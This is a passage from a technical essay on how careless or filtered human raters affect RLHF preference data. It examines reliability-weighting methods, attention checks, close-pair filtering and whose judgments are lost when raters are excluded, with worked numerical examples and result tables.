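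A rater-level weight also penalizes raters who receive more long pairs. If two people behave identically, but 80% of one's pairs are short and 80% of the other's are long, their average η will be 0.84 and 0.36, respectively. The weight would discount the second person's careful labels on short pairs by almost two-thirds.

Hard pairs can lose weight in the same way, especially when the developer uses disagreement as a sign of unreliability. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability with a Dawid–Skene model and combine the votes on each pair into one label. They then multiply the DPO loss by a number that depends on how far the reliable raters agree:

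multiplier = (1 + tanh(s/λ)) / 2

The agreement s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split, and λ controls how steeply the multiplier rises with s. For five equally reliable raters and λ = 1, the multiplier is 0.88 after a 5–0 vote and 0.51 after a 3–2 vote. It can't fall below 0.5, so disputed pairs keep some influence.

The multiplier is the same whether the two dissenters read carefully or not at all. It also doesn't correct the label. After a 3–2 vote for A, the combined label is A, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, only more slowly. Training on all five labels would instead push the model toward a 60% preference and a gap of 0.41. Huang and colleagues argue that their reliability scores don't unfairly penalize people who receive ambiguous pairs. But the Dawid–Skene model doesn't account for how close a pair is, so the scores can only partly adjust for difficulty.

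Losing close pairs does considerable harm, as Wu's experiments suggested. For careful raters, the information a label contains about the score gap is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a tie, 0.16 for an 80/20 pair and only 0.01 for a 99/1 pair.

A developer can limit the damage by comparing raters only on pairs of similar length and difficulty, and by scaling the weights so that each group of pairs keeps its share of the total. This works only if some raters in each group were paying attention. If nobody read the long pairs properly, scaling up their weights only restores the noise. A loss that models random answering can still recover the correct gap if η is right, but at η = 0.2 it needs nearly 40 labels to match one careful label on an 80/20 pair, so it is cheaper to pay people for the time it takes to read.

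## Does down-weighting inattentive feedback improve the trained model?

A developer who knows every rater's η can correct for carelessness. But developers can only estimate η, and real people may be careless in ways the formula doesn't describe, so training experiments are needed to tell whether the correction helps. Cai and Li filtered by estimated attentiveness, but on simulated users. Huang and colleagues studied real raters and scored them on reliability, which also reflects skill and conformity.

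### Using a weaker model to find careless users

Because developers can't give chatbot users gold questions, Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user will pick the stronger model's response more often than not, while a user who clicks at random will pick it half the time:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

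Here μ is the stronger model's win rate among attentive users. If μ = 0.9, a user who picks the stronger model 43 times out of 50 (86%) has an estimated η of 0.36/0.4 = 0.9. One who picks it 29 times (58%) has an estimated η of 0.08/0.4 = 0.2.

Fifty clicks give only a rough estimate of one user's attentiveness, so the method also estimates how attentiveness varies across all users. It starts with a guess at this distribution, uses the guess and each user's clicks to infer the likely values of that user's η, updates the distribution to match, and repeats. The developer then ranks users by inferred η and discards the labels of those at the bottom.

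As with p earlier, the developer can estimate only the product η(μ − 1/2) from the clicks. To separate μ from η, the developer needs outside information, such as a plausible range for μ or a few dozen pairs labeled by experts. With 50 expert labels and a true μ of 0.74, the estimate of μ has a typical error of six percentage points, which would change every estimate of η by about a quarter. The ranking of users would stay the same because every η would be off by the same factor. In Cai and Li's simulations, using a rough prior for μ identified attentive users about as well as using the true value.

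A μ that differs between users is a bigger problem. Suppose the developer assumes μ = 0.8, but one user asks simple questions that both models answer well, so even attentive people prefer the stronger model only 60% of the time. This user reads everything but gets an η of 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic, or using a reward model to estimate μ for each user's prompts. With the second option, who counts as attentive depends partly on an existing reward model.

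### Results with simulated users

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who labeled up to 50 pairs each, about 20,000 labels in total. They created two populations. In the first, 80% of users had an η of 0.98 and the rest had 0.2. In the second, attentiveness varied continuously around an average of 0.75. They removed the 20% of users with the lowest inferred η, trained two open models with DPO, and measured how often each trained model beat its own starting point:

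| Trained model | Source of prompts | Users | All labels | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Two types | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Continuous | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Two types | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Continuous | 67% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Two types | 52% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Continuous | 51% | 52% |
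| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Two types | 58% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Continuous | 56% | 60% |

Filtering helped in all eight cases, by about four points on average. In the two-type population, the cutoff removed exactly as many users as there were careless ones, a number a real developer wouldn't know. When Cai and Li varied the cutoff for the continuous population, keeping 80% of users worked best. A less attentive population, with an average η of 0.5, needed a stricter cutoff. In each population, the harm from losing data eventually outweighed the benefit of cleaner labels as the cutoff became stricter.

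They also varied the gap between the two models that wrote the responses, and added a comparison that a developer could never run, in which they filtered users by their true η:

| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All labels | Filtered by inferred η | Filtered by true η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
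| Qwen 7B and Qwen 7B | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method fails when the two models are equally good, because attentive and careless users then both pick each model half the time, and the filter effectively removes users at random. Removing a random fifth of the users left the win rate at 59%, so the gains in the other rows probably don't come from training on less data.

With a μ of 0.98, on the other hand, the developer hardly needs users, because always picking the stronger model would label 98% of pairs correctly, while the simulated users in the continuous population got 87.5% right. The middle row is the most useful test, but even there the developer has to show real users responses from a model it knows to be worse.

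### The simulator was also the judge

Cai and Li say they couldn't hire users, so they simulated them with an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. For each pair of responses, a simulated user chose the higher-scoring one with probability η and otherwise flipped a coin. They then used the same reward model to judge whether the trained models had improved. The win rates therefore measure how well DPO recovered one reward model's preferences from noisy copies of them.

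The simulated users also behaved exactly as the formula assumes. None preferred long responses when not reading, and none who read carefully disagreed with the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it provides little evidence about real users. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, which didn't depend on the reward model, changed by at most three points after filtering, and some fell.

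The gains are also surprisingly large for the change in the data. In the continuous population, removing the least attentive fifth, even with perfect knowledge of η, raises the average η only from 0.75 to 0.81 and lowers the share of wrong labels from 12.5% to 9.7%. On UltraFeedback, this filter apparently gained nine points with the true η and six with the inferred one. On HelpSteer3, it gained one point. Cai and Li give no margins of error, so chance may explain part of this difference.

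Finished chatbots may be more sensitive to noise than the reward models in earlier experiments. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which raising the share of wrong labels by ten percentage points cut win rates by tens of points.

### Real raters, scored on reliability

Huang and colleagues tested their method, RGPO, on the helpfulness judgments in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. RGPO uses a Dawid–Skene model to score raters and infer one label per pair, then gives pairs more weight when reliable raters agree. Raters could choose A, B or a tie. A rater's reliability score is their average chance of choosing the correct label, so someone who answers at random scores about 0.33. Raters averaged 0.65 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2. Some MultiPref raters scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled very few pairs, so a developer who removed them for carelessness would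 be acting on too little data.

The next table compares training with and without RGPO. It covers DPO and two of its variants: IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between the two responses, and SimPO, which scores responses without reference to the starting model. On both benchmarks, a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for answer length.

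| Data | Method | Llama 8B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Llama 8B, Arena-Hard (%) | Qwen 7B, AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Qwen 7B, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
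| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |

RGPO did better in 32 of the 36 comparisons, which include AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate, but only 15 of these improvements were statistically significant, and 10 of the 15 involved SimPO. The four declines were small and all occurred with Qwen. The researchers used a single random seed, so the significance tests can't account for differences between training runs.

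The largest gains only partly offset the harm done by ordinary training. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO training cut Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the score was 26.1%, still below where it was before training. With DPO, the typical improvement was one to three points.

### Why the gain may not come from better raters

RGPO changes both the labels and the weights, so Huang and colleagues also tried each change alone, using Llama, DPO and MultiPref. In a separate comparison, they kept ordinary DPO but dropped labels that the raters themselves had marked "not confident" or "random guess":

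| Version | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 39.5 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Weights only | 39.0 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Inferred labels only | 40.1 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Both (RGPO) | 40.7 | 38.3 | 46.6 |
| Low-confidence labels removed | 38.7 | 36.1 | 45.2 |

The weights didn't help on their own and added about a point when combined with the inferred labels. This isn't surprising, because at the default setting of λ = 1 they only range from 0.50 to 0.88. The best length-corrected score, 39.1%, came from the flattest weights (λ = 3), which range from 0.50 to 0.66, and the worst, 36.1%, came from the steepest (λ = 0.5). This is the opposite of what we would expect if discounting disputed pairs were valuable. But the score at λ = 2.5 was 36.4%, so two neighboring settings differed by almost as much as RGPO and ordinary DPO,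 which suggests that a lot of the variation is chance.

Most of the gain came from the inferred labels, which also shrank the dataset because all the methods discard ties. Simple voting tied on 12% of pairs in each dataset, while RGPO's inferred labels tied on 29% of MultiPref pairs and 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On MultiPref, the extra ties cut the training data from 9,177 pairs to 7,424. RGPO also took 19% less time per pass through the data, about what we would expect from 19% fewer pairs.

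RGPO may therefore have helped by removing disputed pairs, whoever labeled them. For one MultiPref prompt, which asks for good ways to keep food warm, the two responses are similar lists and the four raters split evenly. RGPO treated the first list as the winner and gave the pair a low weight, but the split doesn't suggest that any rater was careless.

The confidence filter was meant to rule out the simpler explanation that dropping doubtful data is enough. It removed only 1,712 of 41,844 labels (4%), while RGPO discarded an extra 17% of all pairs. The filter still achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. For a fair comparison, both methods should have removed the same amount of data.

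The HelpSteer2 results are even harder to attribute to better raters, because that dataset doesn't record who gave each label. Huang and colleagues treated all the labels listed first as coming from one rater, all those listed second as coming from another, and so on. They found that these positions had different scoring patterns, and argue that the patterns contain useful information about quality. But each position combines labels from different people, and the later positions are filled only on pairs with more labels. The improvement must therefore come at least partly from something other than differences between individual raters.

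### Removing close pairs without judging raters

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed doubtful pairs without using any information about raters. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. They then trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a chatbot. As a control, they removed the same number of pairs at random.

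GPT-4 judged how often the chatbot beat the dataset's preferred responses on 512 prompts. The researchers tried keeping 40% to 90% of the data, and these are the best results for each method:

| Chatbot | All pairs | Best random subset | Best large-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

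For Mistral, removing pairs at random beat using the full dataset by 4.5 points. Without that control, the whole 10.7-point gain from the large-gap subset would have looked like the effect of choosing better pairs. Some of the gain from random removal is probably luck, because each filtered figure is the best of six attempts while the full dataset had only one, and a win rate on 512 prompts has a standard error of about two points.

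Keeping the large-gap pairs still clearly beat random removal, perhaps because many of the small-gap pairs had poor labels. When Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 training pairs, it agreed with the original label on 83% of the fifth with the largest gaps and on fewer than half of the fifth with the smallest. RGPO's extra ties may well be small-gap pairs like these. If so, a developer could get much of the benefit from score gaps alone, without scoring raters.

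### Learning reliability during training

Cao and colleagues build the estimate of reliability into the training of the chatbot. As in Crowd-BT, each rater has a quality q, the chance that a label matches the true preference. During training, their method calculates the probability that each label is correct:

w = qy / (qy + (1 − q)(1 − y))

Here y is the probability that the model in training gives to the rater's choice. The loss pushes the model towards the chosen response with weight w and towards the rejected one with weight 1 − w. For a rater with q = 0.8, w is 0.80 when y = 0.5 and rises to 0.97 when y = 0.9. When y = 0.1, w drops to 0.31, so the loss pushes the model mostly towards the response the rater rejected.

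The method then updates q to the average w of the rater's labels. Frequent disagreement with the model lowers a rater's estimated reliability, so the next disagreement counts for even less. This works well against random clicking, but it reverses the sincere votes of a careful rater with unusual preferences. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each rater's true reliability if the model already predicts preferences perfectly, which is a strong assumption at the start of training.

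They report gains of up to 7.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 across four training methods and an improvement on MultiPref. Their measure of reliability reflects errors of every kind, including those caused by lack of expertise or misunderstood instructions, so these gains don't isolate the effect of attention.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the temperature method to learn scores and rater reliability together for a fixed set of items. As in Cai and Li's work, doubling every score and halving every rater's β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so they remove the ambiguity by fixing the overall spread of the scores. Their method beat existing ones on real and simulated comparisons, especially when there were many random clickers. However, it ranks items that people have already compared, whereas a reward model has to score new responses.

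Other versions of DPO handle noise without tracking raters. Besides rDPO, which requires the error rate in advance, Cao and colleagues describe Hölder-DPO, which cancels the influence of extreme outliers, and ROPO, which discards or down-weights very uncertain labels. If one of these works as well as a method that scores raters, the developer doesn't need to collect evidence about them.

### When everyone skims the same pairs

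Removing raters can't help if all of them overlook the same differences. Xing (2026) shows in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that uneven attention across pairs can make Bradley–Terry training rank responses in the wrong order even when the majority is right on every pair.

Suppose A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0. Everyone notices what is wrong with C when it appears beside B, but A's advantages are hard to spot, so only a tenth of the score gap reaches the raters' choices in any pair that includes A:

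| Pair | True gap | Gap that affects choices | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| B and C | 1 | 1.0 | 73.1% |

If each pair has the same number of labels, the Bradley–Terry ranking follows the total share of wins. A's total is 0.525 + 0.550 = 1.075, and B's is 0.475 + 0.731 = 1.206. B therefore ranks first, although most raters preferred A to B. Raters barely looked at the pairs that include A, but giving those pairs less weight doesn't fix the ranking, because B's clear win over C then influences it even more.

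Xing proves that choices alone aren't enough to separate the true gap, the rater's attention and any default habit. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, Xing found more circular preferences than chance would produce, and no single set of scores can represent these. Uneven attention would cause them, but they could also arise because visitors value different qualities in different chatbots.

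### What a convincing test would compare

None of these training experiments selected people by attention checks, response times or reading traces. The closest is the work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who used response times to rank the strength of preferences and found no benefit with real raters. To test attentiveness itself, a developer would need evidence from outside the labels, such as repeated pairs and gold questions, and would then train several versions of the same model:

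| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| All labels, ordinary loss | The starting point |
| Remove the least attentive 20% of raters | Whether filtering helps |
| Remove a random 20% of raters | Whether any smaller dataset would do as well |
| Remove the same number of labels from the closest pairs | Whether the gain comes from dropping doubtful pairs |
| Keep all labels and assume one error rate for everyone | Whether the developer needs to identify careless raters |
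| Keep all labels and use each rater's own η | Whether a correction beats removal |

Both versions that remove raters should lose the same number of labels, with the same mix of short, long, easy and difficult pairs. Otherwise the attention filter might do better because it removes a different kind of text. The developer should also train each version several times, since a gain of one or two points could easily come from the random seed.

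New raters should then compare the finished models' responses without knowing which version wrote them. An automatic judge may share the biases of the careless labels, and ordinary accuracy measures can miss the difference. Lin and colleagues trained some reward models after removing close pairs and others after removing random pairs. The reward models were about equally accurate on test pairs, but the chatbots trained with them performed differently. Wu also concludes that standard metrics don't reveal the damage from unstable labels, and recommends that raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose. The new raters need enough paid time to read everything. The developer shouldn't select them with the same gold questions used to decide whose labels to keep, because the new raters would then tend to share the outlook of those who passed.

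If one version truly wins 54% of direct comparisons, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,200 independent judgments. At 105 seconds each, that is about 35 hours of reading. Detecting a true win rate of 52% would take four times as long.

The earlier calculations suggest that attention-based removal will have its clearest advantage if careless raters share a shortcut, such as picking the longer response. The test should therefore include plenty of prompts where the shorter response is better, with results for those prompts reported separately.

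## Whose judgments are lost when raters are filtered for attention?

Suppose a developer asks two groups of raters to compare responses A and B. Group X makes up 70% of the raters and picks A 40% of the time. Group Y makes up the other 30% and picks A 80% of the time. Response A therefore wins with 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 52% of the votes.

The developer then runs an attention check that removes 10% of X and 40% of Y, although all of these people read the responses. Out of 100 raters, 63 from X and 18 from Y remain. A now gets 39.6 of the 81 votes, or 49%, and loses.

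The shift equals the change in Y's share times the gap between the groups' preferences. Y's share fell from 30% to 22%, and the gap was 40 points, so A lost about three points. A shift this small would hardly matter on a pair where 80% of raters agree. But if Y tends to prefer the same kind of response on thousands of pairs, the reward model will score that kind too low on all of them.

### Who fails

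Berinsky, Margolis and Sances reported in 2014 that passing an attention check is correlated with politically relevant characteristics. A survey that drops everyone who fails therefore describes a different population from the one it sampled.

Saravanos and colleagues found less cause for concern. Among their 564 MTurk workers, gender, income and race had no significant link with failing a check. They report no link with age either, although their table of correlations shows a small one (0.11), apparently because older people were less likely to rush. The result for race is weak evidence, because only 27 participants were Black. With a failure rate around 22%, a group that small has a standard error of eight percentage points, so only a gap of about 16 points or more would have been statistically significant.

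Familiarity with the kind of product in the survey mattered more. Each step up in experience raised a participant's odds of counting as attentive by 62%.

These workers were also not typical of the public. *Digital Literacy and Online Political Behavior* (2022) reports that people's digital skills vary widely and are related to age, but that online convenience samples hide this variation because they select for people who already have the skills. People who struggle with web pages are missing from such samples even before an attention check removes anyone. A check that is fair to crowdworkers may therefore still work badly on a chatbot's ordinary users.

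Filters based on agreement can also affect groups unequally. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared each annotator's labels with the combined labels in a dataset of judgments about whether text is positive or negative. Agreement scores averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, while differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (about 0.26). But if the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff that removes 10% of the White annotators would remove about 15% of the Black annotators.

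Projects often filter raters by both attention checks and agreement with other raters. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, excluded an annotator who passed the attention checks but had a kappa of only 0.13 with the others on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. The checks gave no sign of carelessness, and the annotator may have misunderstood the question or had a different idea of what counts as negative. The study excluded another annotator for missing one of three attention checks. A careful person who passes each check 95% of the time would miss at least one of three 14% of the time.

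### Removing people after they have seen the material

In experiments, dropping people who fail an attention check can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose a developer has 1,000 people score a chatbot that writes short responses and another 1,000 score one that writes long responses. Half of each group is patient and gives every response 8 out of 10, while the other half is impatient and gives every response 4. With everyone's scores counted, both chatbots average 6.

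Everyone who sees the short responses passes an attention check at the end. Half the impatient people who see the long responses have stopped reading by then and fail. Once the developer removes them, the second chatbot's average is (500 × 8 + 250 × 4) / 750 = 6.7. It seems better only because its long responses caused half of the harsher judges to fail the check.

If raters take the attention check before they see any responses, the responses can't affect who fails. But an early check misses people who become careless later. Having every rater judge both chatbots is safer, because removing a rater then removes one score from each chatbot.

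### Who was removed from DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) wanted to preserve differences of opinion about whether chatbot conversations are safe. For one part of the dataset, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. The researchers then removed 19 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

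Aroyo and colleagues don't list who these 19 were, but they give the make-up of the group before and after:

| Raters | Before | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennials | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
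| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |

Men were almost three times as likely as women to be filtered out. Chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in 25. Because the table compares raters in three ways, one such gap is not very surprising. The absence of any Latine raters among the 19 could also be due to chance.

The removals probably had little effect on the overall results. Women's share of raters rose from 50% to 55%, so if men and women differed by ten points in how often they called a conversation unsafe, the overall figure would move by less than half a point.

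It is harder to tell whether the 19 excluded raters were careless. Aroyo and colleagues counted how many conversations each rater finished in less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds. They combined these counts with other signs and made the final decision by hand. Someone who called all 350 conversations safe was probably not reading, since experts rated about a fifth of them as extremely harmful. It is less clear whether a fast rater with varied answers was careless. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

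### Are inconsistent raters careless?

A developer could avoid demographic differences in who fails attention checks by judging raters on their consistency instead. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100.

Researchers looked for pairs of very similar items that one person had scored at least 15 points apart, and found 136 among 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). For the median rater, the share was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms, so they conclude that inconsistency is normal and not the fault of a few bad raters.

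These rates include many reasonable differences in scoring. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had essentially identical responses, and a person may well score different responses differently. A further check in the same paper, at the same similarity threshold, classed 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) as inconsistent. PRISM participants often scored several models' answers to one prompt, as in the question about South Africa's president, so this larger count may consist mostly of pairs with different answers. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differ in ways that, by the researchers' own analysis, should change the score. One of these pairs consists of a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details it keeps about its pupils.

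The 44 PRISM cases described earlier are better evidence of inconsistency because the prompt, response and model were the same each time. But they rarely show whether the rater had no opinion or wasn't reading.

The three PluriHarms pairs that ask for the same thing in different words are more informative. In 16.7% of these cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

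This part of the data supports their view that inattention is not the main cause. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in only 5% of cases for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, but in 22% for requests about finding software flaws and 24% for the reactor. If people clicked at random on 4% of items, we would expect differences this large in about 5% of cases for the Goldman Sachs pair and a similar share for the others. Random clicking therefore explains only a small part of the 22% and 24%.

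Skimming is harder to rule out than random clicking. The first reactor request averaged 80 and the second 65. Random clicks would pull both averages towards the middle rather than separate them. But someone who only glances at the requests may react to "ignoring alarms" in the first and miss the equivalent phrase in the second.

### Would filtering remove milder judgments?

Ghafouri and colleagues then used a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, they calculated

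inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores drawn at random

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across the whole dataset.

Raters with higher ratios tended to judge requests as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score. The half with lower ratios gave scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters equally gives too much influence to unstable, permissive judgments.

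The 13 points are the difference between the average scores of two halves of the raters, though the paper's abstract presents them as the amount by which filtering changes the average score. Removing one half would change the overall average by only half as much, or about 6.6 points.

They also report that filtering flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. They repeatedly drew five raters, counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the majority verdicts with those from the full pool. Using only the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. They don't explain how they got 18.6% from these counts. If the simulation covered all 150 requests in PluriHarms, 17 flips would be 11%, and only the combined 28 flips, at 18.7%, would come close to the published figure.

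This filter removes half the raters, not just a few extreme ones, and the simulation had no control that removed a random half. Some verdicts are so close that almost any change in the pool could flip them.

A consistent rater can still have a high ratio, because the requests within a theme differ. Suppose a theme contains three mild and three graphic requests about cruelty to animals. One rater gives the mild ones 40 and the graphic ones 90, for a variance of 625. A second rater gives all six 100, for a variance of zero. If both have an overall variance of 900, their ratios are about 0.7 and 0. The filter would favor the second rater, who could have scored every request by its topic without reading the rest. The first rater's ratio is closer to that of someone who clicks at random, which is near 1.

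The upper limit of the scale adds to the problem because it can make a rater with a high opinion look steadier than an equally certain rater with a middling one. Suppose two raters both waver by up to 20 points. One has an average view of 50 and gives scores between 30 and 70. The other has an average view of 95 and gives scores between 75 and 100, because the scale stops there.

Dividing by each rater's overall variance corrects for people who give high scores to everything, but not for someone who gives about 95 to every violent request and 5 to every harmless one. This person's overall variance is large, but the scores within each theme can hardly vary, so the ratio is tiny. Scores near zero have equally little room to vary, but high scores are likely to matter more in a dataset about harm. Part of the −0.65 may therefore come from the scale itself. Ghafouri and colleagues could test this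 by repeating their analysis on themes with average scores near 50, or by measuring consistency with repeated items.

The ratio had no clear link to age, race, education, income or politics, but the model covered only 97 raters, so it can't exclude moderate differences. Women had slightly higher ratios than men, though the difference fell just short of significance. If the difference is real, a filter on this ratio would remove more women, whereas the DICES filter removed more men.

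Filtering would most clearly affect which opinions the labels reflect. If a developer removed the raters with the highest ratios, the remaining harm labels would be stricter, and a chatbot trained on them might refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the effect of such filtering on reward models as an open empirical question.

### Keeping careless labels also changes the result

In the opening example, the check wrongly removed careful raters. Suppose instead that the 7 raters it flagged in X and the 12 it flagged in Y had clicked at random. Keeping them doesn't preserve Y's views, because the 12 contribute about 6 votes for A, while 12 careful members of Y would have contributed 9.6. Even with the flagged raters included, A gets 49.1% and loses. If they instead use a shortcut and pick the longer response, B, nine times in ten, A gets only 41.5%.

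The next table compares five ways of handling the flagged raters. The correct figure is 52% in every column, assuming the flagged raters would have voted like the rest of their group had they read the responses.

| What the developer does | Flagged raters were careful | Flagged raters clicked at random | Flagged raters favored the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 52.0% | 49.1% | 41.5% |
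| Give flagged raters half weight | 50.6% | 49.0% | 44.8% |
| Remove flagged raters | 48.9% | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Remove the worst 19% of each group | 52.0% | 49.7% | 46.6% |
| Remove flagged raters, then restore the 70/30 balance | 52.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |

Half weight limits the damage if the check is wrong, but it leaves careless raters some influence if the check is right. The random-answering loss has a related weakness when groups disagree. It learns more from labels with a high η, so it leans towards the group with more attentive raters unless the developer fits each group separately.

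Removing the same share of raters from each group keeps the balance between groups. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) similarly suggests discarding weighted portions of the data from each demographic group so that cleaning doesn't eliminate some people's views. But if carelessness really is more common in one group, equal removal discards careful members of the other group and keeps careless members of the first. It may also treat two raters with the same record differently because of their group.

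Reweighting works best here. Each remaining member of Y counts 1.5 times as much as each remaining member of X. This loses little precision, since the 81 weighted votes are about as precise as 78 unweighted ones.

However, reweighting assumes that the people who remain think like the people the check removed. Suppose the 40% of Y who failed would pick A 95% of the time, while the other 60% would pick it 70% of the time. Y's overall figure is still 80%, but the developer now sees only the 70% from those who passed. Restoring the balance then puts A at 49%, so A loses again. This could easily happen if older members of Y fail more often and like A more. The developer also has to know which group each rater belongs to, which is rarely possible with chatbot users.

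### Choosing fairer checks

A better attention check reduces the need for such corrections. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) gave each annotator two explicit instructions and two ordinary posts on which all previous annotators, from every country, had agreed. Someone with unusual views on the disputed posts could still pass. Gold questions selected by a reward model lack this safeguard, because the model can assign high confidence to a pair on which groups of people disagree.

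Annotators had to answer all four questions correctly to pass, so a careful person who gets each one right 95% of the time would fail 19% of the time. Agreement between the countries in the project doesn't guarantee agreement among people from elsewhere.

Developers can test their attention checks by showing raters some pairs twice. If flagged members of a group repeat their earlier choices as often as everyone else, and don't seem to follow a rule such as picking the longer response, they were probably reading and the check flagged them wrongly. Developers should examine the results for each group separately, since a check can be accurate overall and still fail in a small group.

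Reporting results with and without the flagged raters also helps. Berinsky, Margolis and Sances recommended showing results at different levels of attention, and Aroyo and colleagues included the flagged raters in their published counts. For a reward model, the developer could publish the share of pairs whose preferred response changes after filtering, next to the share that changes after removing the same number of raters at random. If the two shares are similar, the filter is probably changing only the pairs on which raters were almost evenly split.

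### Instruments, witnesses and representatives

Restoring a 70/30 balance makes sense only if the labels are meant to represent these two groups. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning their choice counts because they represent the public, whether or not it matches some correct answer.

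What counts as a fair exclusion depends on the purpose. The examples in this table are Coyne's:

| The rater's role | Example | Is disagreement a reason to remove the rater? |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' instrument | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Yes, if the rater often disagrees with the designers |
| A witness to facts | Is this medication dose correct? | Yes, if it reveals a lack of knowledge |
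| A witness to a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat certain words from popular songs? | No, because the developer wants to measure the disagreement |
| A representative | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | No, because the rater is there to help decide |

Coyne classes InstructGPT under the first role. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they screened out applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That rule suits a rater who acts for the designers, but it would undermine a project that wanted to learn what the public thinks. In DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with the expert's safety label on 34% of conversations, usually because they called a conversation safe and the expert called it unsafe. A person who always sided with the majority would match the expert only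 66% of the time, so a developer using a 75% rule would reject the most typical rater.

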